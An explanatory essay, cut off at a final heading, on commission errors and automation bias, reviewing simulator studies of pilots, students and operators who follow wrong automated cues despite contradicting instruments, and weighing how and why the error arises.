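# Commission errors: why people follow wrong automated cues against contrary evidence

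## What is a commission error, and what counts as contrary evidence?

A commission error occurs when a person acts on a wrong alert, diagnosis or recommendation from an automated system, even though other information available at the time suggests that the system is wrong. Researchers working on airliner cockpits brought the term into the study of automation in the 1990s. Others have since applied it to plant operators, doctors, recruiters and people who take advice from AI systems.

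In the standard example of a commission error, a cockpit computer falsely warns that one of an airliner's two engines is on fire, while every gauge for that engine reads normal. The pilot shuts the engine down anyway, and the airplane has to reach an airport on the other one. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, built situations like this into simulated flights for pilots of computerized cockpits.

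The fire message is an automated cue, which is any alert, diagnosis, mark or recommendation that a machine gives to a person who must decide. The computer that produces it is a decision aid because it leaves the decision to the pilot. If the computer shut the engine down by itself, it would not be a decision aid, and the shutdown could hardly be the pilot's error. The gauge readings are the contrary evidence, and checking the cue against them before acting is verification. Compliance means acting when a machine signals, as distinct from taking the absence of a signal to mean that no action is needed.

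In an omission error, by contrast, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not report it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and misses a drift in altitude. No alert sounds, although the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

The two errors can be harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a driver whose gauges show a hot engine and a problem with the oil pressure. The driver presses a button that makes the car's computer check every engine function, and the computer finds nothing wrong. If the driver carries on home and ruins the engine, this could be a commission error, acting on a cue, or an omission error, failing to act for lack of one. Commission error seems the better name because an explicit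 all-clear is a diagnosis. If the computer had displayed nothing, it would be an omission error.

Both errors come from one tendency, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in 1996. They described it as people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so people rely on the cue instead of seeking out and working through the information themselves. The phrase is also used well outside aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats it in full.

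That phrase covers both seeking information and processing it, and more recent definitions tend to keep only the processing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which seems to describe someone who has the information in mind and gives it too little weight. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors as following incorrect AI advice "despite possessing contradictory clinical information". But a clinician can possess a test result in a patient's file and never open the file. Skitka's definition covers both people who follow the machine without verifying and people who follow it despite contrary indications.

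### When following a wrong cue counts as the error

Someone commits a commission error only when four conditions hold: the cue was wrong, contrary evidence was available, there was time to use it, and the evidence deserved more weight than the cue. In the engine fire example, one of these conditions is missing.

Suppose the engine is on fire and the gauges have failed. A pilot who follows the automated warning and shuts the engine down without checking the gauges does the right thing, but by luck. The same habit produces a commission error when the warning is wrong and the gauges are right, so the habit and the error need separate names.

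If the fire warning is false and the pilot has no gauges to check it against, the pilot who shuts down the healthy engine has followed a wrong cue, but the fault lies with the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues treat contrary evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. On their account, a pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the flight instruments may be showing the bias, but not if there are no such discrepancies to see.

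Contrary evidence doesn't have to be in plain view to count as available. It may be on a dial in front of the pilot, several menus deep, or apparent only when somebody puts two readings together. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system in which each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and then shows for ten seconds. A trained operator can check most of the aid's diagnoses by opening two to four readings.

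Jovchevski and colleagues propose a test that fits such cases. Evidence counts if the person could recognize it as contradictory "with optimal cognitive effort given role-appropriate expertise". A shadow on a scan can therefore count for a radiologist but not for the patient. Information in the system does not count if poor design or an overwhelming workload puts it out of practical reach. Optimal effort is a demanding standard, though, because nobody gives it to every alert in a long shift. An investigator who already knows the outcome will also think almost any clue was recognizable. Reasonable effort would be a safer standard, and closer to the exception that Jovchevski and colleagues make for unreasonable costs.

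If the gauges work but the pilot has only two seconds to decide, we can learn little from a wrong shutdown about how the pilot treats evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this point to Lavender, an AI system that the Israel Defense Forces used to draw up lists of potential targets during the Gaza war. There is evidence that analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within a few seconds, and some observers have called this automation bias. The three researchers reply that, to the extent that the analysts could not reasonably have had time to verify the targets, the resulting killings are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. This moves the blame from the analysts to whoever set the pace. The term "automation bias" would still apply to an analyst who had ten minutes to check a target but took ten seconds.

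Researchers also list workload and time pressure among the influences on automation bias, so at some point a cause of the error becomes a reason not to call it an error. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition marks that point only with the word "unreasonable".

The remaining question is how much weight the contrary evidence deserves, since gauges fail too. Suppose the pilot knows that the computer is right 99 times in 100 and the gauges only 80 times in 100. With no other information, following the computer is the better choice, even on a day when it turns out to be wrong, so a bad outcome alone does not prove that the pilot weighed the evidence badly.

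Laboratory studies can ensure by design that the contrary evidence is more reliable than the automated cue. Skitka told participants in simulated flights that their automated aid could err but their other instruments were 100 percent accurate, so they should have trusted the instruments whenever the two conflicted. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) accordingly describes people obeying a false prompt "even when foolproof instruments contradicted it". Hospitals and real cockpits have no foolproof instruments, so deciding which source to believe there requires weighing the reliability of each source and the consequences of each possible mistake.

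### Two routes to the same mistake

When all four conditions hold, the pilot who shut down the healthy engine may still have made the error in different ways. One is blinding, in which the pilot relied on the warning and never checked the gauges, or glanced at them without taking in what they showed. Another is information rejection bias, in which a person takes in the contrary evidence but discounts it or reinterprets it to fit the cue. The pilot may have understood that the gauges were normal but reasoned that the computer was more reliable, or that the fire must have damaged the sensors.

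Researchers have made much the same distinction under different names. Skitka contrasts "short-circuited analysis", in which people act without seeking other information, with "discounting", in which they notice the information but give it less weight than the automated source. If short-circuited analysis is the right explanation, commission and omission errors are both lapses of vigilance, whereas if discounting is right, commission errors have a distinct psychological cause, because the cue changes how people interpret everything else they see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar pair of explanations: users overlook signs of error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

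Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a cue without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they follow it even though they are aware of that evidence. "Weak" refers to how little the person thinks, not to how much harm results, so a pilot who never checks the contrary evidence can lose an airplane as easily as one who sees it and doesn't believe it.

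The two forms reflect two theories of why people rely on machines. One is that people save mental effort by following a cue instead of searching for information themselves. The other is that they overtrust the system, meaning they trust it more than its actual performance warrants. Saving effort explains well why someone would not look at a gauge, but overtrust better explains why someone would look at it, understand it and still follow the cue.

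A person can open the right display and look at the right number without processing it, a failure that fits neither pair of names. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) uses the same label for errors with software that advises clinicians. Looking without seeing is a form of blinding because the person never takes in the evidence, though to an observer it looks like diligent checking.

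| What happens to the contrary evidence | Route | Skitka | Jovchevski and colleagues | Manzey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person does not check it, or checks only part | Blinding | Short-circuited analysis | Weak automation bias | Incomplete cross-checking |
| The person looks at it without processing it | Blinding | No separate name | No clear place | Looking-but-not-seeing |
| The person takes it in and sets it aside | Information rejection bias | Discounting | Strong automation bias | Active discounting |

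The middle row has no clear place in the scheme of weak and strong bias because the scheme doesn't separate whether the person tried to verify the cue from whether they became aware of the evidence against it. The two usually go together, but someone who looks at that evidence without seeing it has tried to verify the cue and is still unaware of the contradiction.

The three rows are hard to tell apart because the operator's final act is the same in each. Manzey and colleagues used a simulator that recorded every reading an operator opened. In one experiment, they stopped the simulation as soon as the operator had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the operator had checked and how the critical readings related to one another. An operator who accepted the diagnosis without opening all the necessary readings had verified incompletely.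 One who had opened them all but could not report them had looked without seeing. One who could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway had discounted the contrary evidence.

This procedure is sensible, but it can misclassify people. Someone who notices a low reading may reinterpret it as normal because the aid's diagnosis implies it should be, and afterwards report it as normal. On the questionnaire, that person would count as looking without seeing, even though they registered the reading and then distorted it.

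Other studies use the order of events to infer how the error came about. An expert makes a judgement, sees the machine's advice, and may then revise the judgement. If the expert changes a right answer to a wrong one, researchers call it a negative consultation. Jovchevski and colleagues count these changes as strong automation bias because the expert had already formed a correct view from the evidence.

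A reviewer of their paper objected that an expert who feels unsure and knows that the system has a good record may be deferring rationally, which shouldn't be called bias. They reply that trust is well placed when it matches what the system can do, whatever the user's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer judges a small-business applicant with irregular but legitimate income "likely creditworthy", without much confidence. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with this sort of income, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate.

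The example works, but for a narrower reason than its inventors suggest. They add that the decision looks biased if it proves incorrect, but the outcome matters little. The deference is unreasonable because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the system about this applicant and let its general record outweigh that reason. If the officer hadn't known about the data, the reviewer's objection would be much stronger. So a negative consultation shows that a person gave up a correct judgement, but it can't show by itself that they should have kept it, which is the fourth condition.

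People also follow cues that they do not believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. They also describe physicians who hesitate to depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing, because doing so may mark them as overprescribers and, in the worst case, they could lose their license. These people are responding to incentives. They have not overlooked the evidence or explained it away, so calling their behavior automation bias would misidentify its cause.

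How a person came to follow the wrong cue affects how one judges them. Jovchevski and colleagues consider it negligent not to check when lives are at stake. They call checking and then yielding "epistemic deference", which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of whose judgement it is. They allow that deference to machines can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify.

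It affects the remedy even more. Countering blinding means getting people to look at the contrary evidence and take it in, for example by putting the engine gauges beside the fire warning or leaving enough time to read them. None of that helps a pilot who has read the gauges and concluded that the computer must have information they lack. That pilot needs a reason to weigh the two sources differently, such as knowledge of how often each has been wrong and in what circumstances. Another instruction to check won't help an operator who already opens every display but absorbs nothing.

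## How often do operators follow a wrong cue that their instruments contradict?

In simulator experiments, operators have followed most of the wrong cues. Students in one study followed about two in three, and in another study every pilot shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. Because the experimenters planted these cues, the rates show what people tend to do when a cue contradicts the instruments. They don't measure how often people make the error on ordinary flights, where a fire warning seldom contradicts the gauges.

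### Engine shutdowns in the simulator

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports an early experiment that compared electronic checklists with paper ones in a simulated emergency involving an engine shutdown. An electronic checklist can automatically sense which steps are complete. The automatic checklist pointed the crew toward shutting down one engine, but the engine instruments showed that this engine was recovering and that the other was more badly damaged. Of the crews with the automatic checklist, 75 percent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those with paper.

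Those percentages probably stand for very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation, in which 12 crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs. Some crews had paper checklists, some had an electronic version that made them acknowledge each completed item, and the rest had one that marked items complete without asking them. If the crews were divided equally, each group had four, and the contrast is between three crews and one.

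A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Suppose four of the eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine whichever checklist they had. Randomly splitting the eight crews into two groups of four would put at least three of those four in the automatic group about a quarter of the time.

The experiment is more useful for its explanation of why a checklist might matter. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that crews gather less information when they rely on the checklist, rather than the airplane's own systems, to tell them the state of the airplane. They expected the same of crews who carry out the steps from memory. On this view, automation is one of several ways to make a procedure so smooth that crews don't stop to check the engine. Some crews with the paper checklist also picked the wrong engine, without any automated cue.

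The 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used a more direct cue, the false engine fire message described earlier. Pilots of computerized airliners flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the message appeared, none of them supported it.

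Every pilot shut the engine down (Aviation Today reports "virtually all"). Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This makes it hard to argue that they shut the engine down as a deliberate policy of playing safe, since they stated the opposite policy when they had time to do so.

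The experiment can't show how much of the response was due to the computer, because no comparison group faced the same false alarm in an older cockpit, with a bell and a red light. Pilots spend years practicing the engine fire drill, and some might have carried it out whatever had prompted it.

When asked to explain their actions, 67 percent of the pilots recalled at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been there. The researchers called this phantom memory. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that pilots "remembered" indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier attributes this to a tendency to see what one expects, and thinks that experience can make it worse. A pilot who knows what an engine fire looks like on the panel can mentally fill in the other signs after seeing a single message.

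A questionnaire after landing cannot show when the distortion occurred. The pilots may have misread the indicators during the flight and sincerely believed that the readings agreed with the warning. Or they may never have looked at the indicators, and later built a memory that made sense of what they had done. The two might feel identical to the pilot, so an operator's own account is weak evidence of how the error came about.

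### Students who knew that the gauges were right

Skitka tested 80 undergraduates in the experiment with infallible gauges, which the team later published as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). The students did a simple on-screen flight task. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge they missed went back to normal after ten seconds.

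Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. The eight flights, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events. For six of these events, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. For another six, the aid displayed nothing although the students needed to respond.

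Afterwards, everyone in the aided group recalled Skitka's instruction that the gauges and other indicators were always accurate. They also underestimated the accuracy of the aid's recommendations, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent.

The 39 students in the analysis made an average of 3.92 commission errors in six chances, or about 65 percent. Nine of them (23.1 percent) followed all six wrong recommendations, another nine followed five, and only one followed none. In another experiment with the same task, which tested training and two-person crews, the average was 3.25 in six, so the high error rate was not limited to one group.

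So general distrust of the machine was not enough to stop people from acting on a particular message. Differences between the students suggest a possible reason. Those who made more commission errors tended to agree that the aid helped them respond more accurately (a correlation of about 0.6) and that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map (nearly 0.7). They also tended to find the task easier, which counts against the idea that they erred more simply because they felt overwhelmed.

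These are strong correlations by the standards of psychology, but participants answered the questionnaire after the flights. Someone who had followed the aid for an hour might well say they had handed over responsibility to it, so the behavior could have caused the attitude. The belief that the aid improved accuracy was also true for most events.

In Skitka's report, students' estimates of how often the aid gave wrong recommendations correlated negatively with their number of commission errors. This supports the reading that students who doubted the aid more made fewer errors, as one would expect if doubt leads to checking. However, the written summary gives the opposite result, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

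Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The abstract of the published paper nevertheless states that the unaided participants outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. Both statements can be right, depending on which events one counts.

On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided students got 83.03 right and the unaided ones 71.85, a gain of about eleven. On the six events where it was silent, the aided students missed 2.44 and the others only 0.18. With the 3.92 commission errors added, the aid's failures led to about six errors, which offset roughly half of the gain. If the students had kept using the aid in the same way, its net benefit would have disappeared at a failure rate of about one event in five.

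A student who ignored the gauges and did exactly what the aid recommended would have scored 88. The actual aided group, which did look at the map and gauges, scored less than one point higher. Skitka notes that people performed almost exactly at the level of the automation, so adding a human with access to perfect information improved the score very little.

The score also weights all mistakes equally. A missed radio call and a needless engine shutdown would each lower the score by one point, although an airline would consider the shutdown more serious.

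### Does it matter whether the machine recommends an action?

The fire message described a problem, and the pilot had to decide how to respond. Researchers call this a status display, as opposed to a command display, which recommends what to do. With a command display, the operator doesn't have to work out the action from the diagnosis, but loses a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this in 1994 with a computer tool for replanning a flight in progress, for instance around bad weather. In one version, pilots sketched their own alternative routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the most automated version, the computer immediately proposed a complete route. When that proposal was poor, pilots who had received it were more likely to accept it and explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had started with their own sketches. The evidence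 against the proposal was less decisive than a gauge reading, since choosing a route involves weighing an uncertain forecast against fuel and time. Accepting a mediocre route is also a much milder mistake than shutting down a good engine.

Pilots face a more dangerous choice when ice builds up on an airplane. Ice can make either the wings or the tailplane (the small horizontal surface at the back) stall, or lose lift. The two stalls require nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make things worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested whether an automated aid would help 27 pilots respond correctly. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response.

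Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) give more details in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, since the experiment was part of their project to develop such an aid. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator that moved. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aid was right 70 percent of the time. Some of the evidence against a wrong message was physical, because the simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that goes with real icing.

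Pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18.08 percent when the aid gave accurate information, and 88.89 percent when it gave inaccurate information. Not all the stalls in the last group were commission errors, because some would have happened without the aid. The increase of almost 59 percentage points over the unaided rate is a better measure of the harm done by the wrong information.

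If those rates held throughout, pilots using an aid that is right 70 percent of the time would have a stall rate of about 39 percent, which is worse than with no aid. The aid would need to be right about 83 percent of the time just to match the stall rate without one. The students' aid could improve their total score because it failed less often and its failures did less damage.

Status and command displays both helped pilots when they were right and hurt when they were wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was particularly harmful when it came as a command, and that it also did much harm when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid can be counted on to be perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from the same experiment. They thought that a command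 might still be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, and that a status display is better when there is time to think or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

That advice is sensible, but the finding behind it is not secure. The comparison between commands and status information had nine pilots in each group. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested icing again with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches, and did not find the same difference between the two kinds of display. The study was not a direct replication, because it mainly tested whether pilots do better with continually updated information about the aid's confidence. Still, a large and general advantage for status displays should have appeared again.

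In 2007, Rovira and colleagues found some support for the distinction outside aviation. In a simulated military task, participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some versions of an automated aid organized the relevant information, while others recommended one or more choices. Participants could check a recommendation against information still on the screen. Accuracy fell from 89 percent to 70 percent when the advice was wrong.

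Wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information, but only when the aid was right 80 percent of the time overall. When the aid was right 60 percent of the time, the form of the advice made no clear difference. A plausible explanation is that people check an unreliable aid's output whatever its form, and that recommendations become risky once the aid is reliable enough for people to stop checking. If so, the icing experiments may disagree partly because the pilots trusted each aid to a different degree. It would also mean that making an aid more reliable can make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong, even though it is wrong less often.

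A status display describes the problem and leaves the operator to decide how to respond, without a recommendation, but it can still cause a commission error if the description is false. In the icing experiment, if the display reported ice on the wings when it was on the tail, a pilot who responded correctly to wing ice still did the wrong thing. The false fire message worked in the same way.

### Why the rates vary so widely

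| Experiment | Participants | Evidence against the wrong cue | What the researchers counted | Result with the wrong cue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic checklist | Airline crews, probably four per group | Engine instruments | Crews that shut down the wrong engine | 75% | 25% with a paper checklist |
| False fire message | Pilots of computerized airliners | Other indicators of fire, all normal | Pilots who shut down the engine | 100% | None |
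| Monitoring aid | 39 students | Gauges and a map, known to be accurate | Wrong recommendations followed | 65% | None |
| Icing aid | 18 pilots with an aid, 9 without | Shaking of the airframe or controls | Stalls | 88.89% | 30% without an aid |
| Targeting aid | Participants in a simulated command task | Information on the same screen | Correct decisions | 70% | 89% |

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The percentages for the two engine experiments are shares of people or crews, the students' figure is a share of wrong cues, and the last two are rates of bad or good outcomes, whatever their cause. In the studies that had a comparison, errors rose by 50 percentage points for the checklist, 59 for icing and 19 for targeting. These increases are easier to compare than the raw rates, but the checklist figure comes from so few crews that the true increase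 could plausibly be close to zero.

The number of wrong cues per person also matters. The false fire message gave each pilot only one chance to shut down the engine, so the result can't distinguish a pilot who would always obey such a message from one who would obey it half the time. The students each had six chances, and their average of 65 percent describes few of them well. Their scores ran from none to six, which suggests that people differ a good deal.

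Adding more wrong cues would measure each person better, but it would change what the experiment measures. A real fire warning is hardly ever false, whereas an aid that is wrong in 30 percent of cases, like the one in the icing experiment, gives users repeated chances to learn to doubt it. Realistic failures are therefore rare, and studying them properly requires many participants who each encounter one. Airline pilots are expensive and busy, so the experiments have mostly had few pilots or many students.

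Rates estimated from small groups are very imprecise. If three crews out of four shut down the wrong engine, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate among all such crews runs from about 19 to 99 percent. The students' average is much more precise, but it describes undergraduates who had two five-minute practice flights and took part for course credit.

The results give no sign that pilots are less prone to the error than students, even though pilots know far more about engines and have far more to lose. They don't rule out a difference either, because none of these experiments gave both groups the same task. Expertise may both help and hurt. It seems to help pilots recognize a reading that doesn't belong, since wrong information did more harm when the icing was unfamiliar. But it also brings well-practiced emergency drills and strong expectations, and Mosier's explanation of phantom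 memory depends on both.

The experiments differ most in how clear the contrary evidence was. The students could spot a wrong message with one glance at a gauge. They had to do this during a continuous joystick task, but the gauge required no interpretation, so their error rate is the hardest to excuse.

The pilots who got the false fire message had to notice that other signs of a fire were missing. A normal temperature reading looks the same as it has all flight, so pilots recognize it as evidence against a fire only if they think about how a fire would have changed it. Mosier makes a related complaint that designers of modern cockpits favor pictures and colors, which encourage a quick overall impression. But checking whether several indicators agree takes deliberate comparison, sometimes with data that are not on the visible page.

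Commission errors are harder still to identify in icing cases. In a survey by Bragg and colleagues' project, 93 percent of 386 airline pilots named looking for ice as their main way of detecting and diagnosing it, although a pilot cannot always see the tail. The answers also showed gaps and misconceptions in the pilots' knowledge of in-flight icing. For a pilot who cannot see the tail and may misunderstand icing, a shudder in the controls barely counts as evidence against the display. Trusting the display over an uncertain reading of the shudder may be reasonable, even if the display turns out to be wrong. In that case, it does not meet the fourth condition for a commission error, that the evidence deserved more weight than the cue.

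Time pressure also affects how thoroughly operators check their instruments. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from indicators that sometimes conflicted. When the indicators conflicted, the pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When the experimenters pressed them for a quick diagnosis, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

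## Does the cue stop people from noticing the contrary evidence?

A wrong cue can lead operators to stop searching early, even when they have plenty of time. In the simulator experiments that recorded operators' checks in the most detail, most operators who made a commission error seem to have missed the contrary evidence rather than rejected it.

The pilot with the false fire message looks at the message first because it is the most conspicuous thing on the panel. It also gives a diagnosis that the pilot would otherwise have to work out from the gauges. The pilot may then stop looking, or may glance at the gauges out of habit without considering what they would show if the engine were really on fire. In both cases, the pilot doesn't notice that the gauges contradict the message, and so has no sense of having overruled them.

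### Why people check less

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built a general model around this idea in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Complacency is the older term for poor monitoring of an automatic system, as when pilots trust the autopilot so much that they stop watching it. They treated complacency and most automation bias as the same problem, in which operators withdraw attention from the information that would reveal a failure. How much attention they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the machine. A trusting operator with several other tasks and a very reliable aid would be especially at risk.

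The model has two feedback loops, which Manzey and colleagues later tested. In the first, each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. Skipping a check does no harm on these occasions, so the operator learns that skipping is safe, which some researchers call learned carelessness. In the second, a failure of the aid lowers trust and increases checking. A reliable aid is right far more often than it fails, but Manzey and colleagues expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single success.

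An inattentive operator with a good aid performs as well as a careful one until the aid fails. Researchers therefore can't tell who is checking from performance while the aid is working, and have to record the checks directly.

People check less partly to save effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. They also check less because they share responsibility with the machine. People often work less hard in a group than alone, and someone who thinks of the aid as a crew member may leave part of the monitoring to it. Consistent with this, Skitka's student participants made more errors if they felt they could off-load responsibility to the aid.

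If people skip checks to save effort, they should skip the difficult ones first. If they skip checks because they are leaving the job to the machine, the difficulty of a check should matter less than whether they think it is their job or the machine's.

### A spacecraft with hidden readings

Manzey and colleagues used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. Then a red alarm comes on, and the operator has to identify the cause and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected system by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues.

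The operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click as quickly as possible on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These smaller jobs compete for attention.

The operator has to click to see each reading, so the computer can log every check. For each fault, the researchers identified the readings an operator must open to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis. They then calculated the share of these that the operator opened between the alarm and the first repair order. The simplest diagnoses require two readings, and others require three or four. The most complex require two readings and two control actions, because the operator has to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart.

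For their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose the faults and divided them at random into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that carried out the whole plan once the student confirmed it. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

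After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the difficulty of the fault is unlikely to explain the errors. If the aid had made no difference, the chance of random assignment putting so few of the errors in the unaided group would have been about 1 in 80.

The type of aid made no detectable difference. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when it came alone, seven when it came with recommended actions, and five when the aid would carry out the plan. These results don't support the idea that commands are more dangerous than descriptions, but a real difference could easily go undetected with only 14 students per group.

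The students without an aid had to work out a diagnosis from the readings, so they had to think about what the readings meant. Those with an aid only had to confirm a diagnosis already on the screen, so they could open the same readings in the same order and think much less about them.

### Looking without seeing

Many of the aided students seem to have done that. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. On average, the students who made the error had not opened a significantly smaller share of the necessary readings than those who caught it.

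Both groups spent the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. This second group therefore spent less time per reading only because the others had slowed down.

Manzey and colleagues took this to mean that the students had kept checking, as their training required, but had stopped paying attention to what they found. That seems the most likely explanation, although the timing alone can't establish it. People slow down when they notice something odd, so catching the error may have caused the extra time rather than resulted from it. A student could also have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it too quickly to slow down.

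The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they asked 88 students what they had seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and the 2012 paper describes it again. All the students used the aid that carried out its own plan. It gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either five or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had also seen it fail at the start.

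Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but when asked after the simulation stopped, four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three thought a nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low, and the fourth could not recall how two readings related to each other.

The last of the 11 students knew about all the contrary evidence but had followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. This was the experiment's only apparent case of active discounting.

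Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. But those who rejected it had discovered a contradiction, which would make the readings easier to remember. The comparison confirms that the two groups processed the readings differently, but it does not show whether inattention while looking at the readings caused the poor memory.

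All three students who answered wrongly about the nitrogen flow remembered it as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied. Inattention alone might produce this pattern if people assume that a reading they haven't taken in was normal. But the pattern also looks like an effect of expectation. After the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had argued that biased interpretation was unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings unambiguously contradicted the diagnosis. These three answers make biased interpretation more plausible than the researchers thought.

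Unlike the pilots who falsely remembered a fire, these students certainly opened the reading they misremembered, since the log recorded it. But the questionnaire doesn't show whether they misread it when they opened it or noticed the low flow and explained it away.

### How experience and effort change checking

The second experiment gave mixed support for the feedback loops. As the model predicts, students' trust in the aid rose while it kept working and fell sharply after a failure. Students who saw it fail at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust. They also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had seen no failure), and the difference lasted all session. The early failure matters for training because only two of the 44 students who had seen one followed the final wrong diagnosis.

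There was less support for the loop in which success leads to carelessness. If the loop were strong, students should have made more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, three of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, compared with six of 22 after five. That difference may be chance, but it is the opposite of what the model predicts. Students' trust ratings rose during the session, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly.

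A two-hour session may be too short to produce learned carelessness. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects develop over months or years in real jobs. Still, these experiments only weakly support the best-known part of the explanation, that people gradually check less as an aid proves reliable.

In the first experiment, students checked less as the aid kept working, but they cut back sensibly. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, and still opened about 93.5 percent of those they needed. Someone who counted only total clicks might have mistaken this for growing complacency.

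The effort a check required had a clearer effect. Students completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1 percent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system. This fits the idea that people save effort, though the decline is small.

For the most complex faults, the students whose aid carried out its own plan completed significantly fewer steps than the other aided groups. Most opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the control actions. They may have been saving effort, or they may have come to think of control actions as the aid's job, because they never had to carry out repairs by hand while it was working. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of leaving these actions to the aid carried over from the repair to the diagnosis.

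Research on AI advice also shows the effect of effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in software, cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking the output is easier than solving the task alone. An explanation that is hard to check would not have that advantage.

But an easy check is not always effective. Opening a reading takes one click, but working out whether it fits the diagnosis takes thought. If the 11 students in the first experiment who opened everything and still followed the aid saved any effort, they did so by thinking less about the readings.

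### When the cue points to a place

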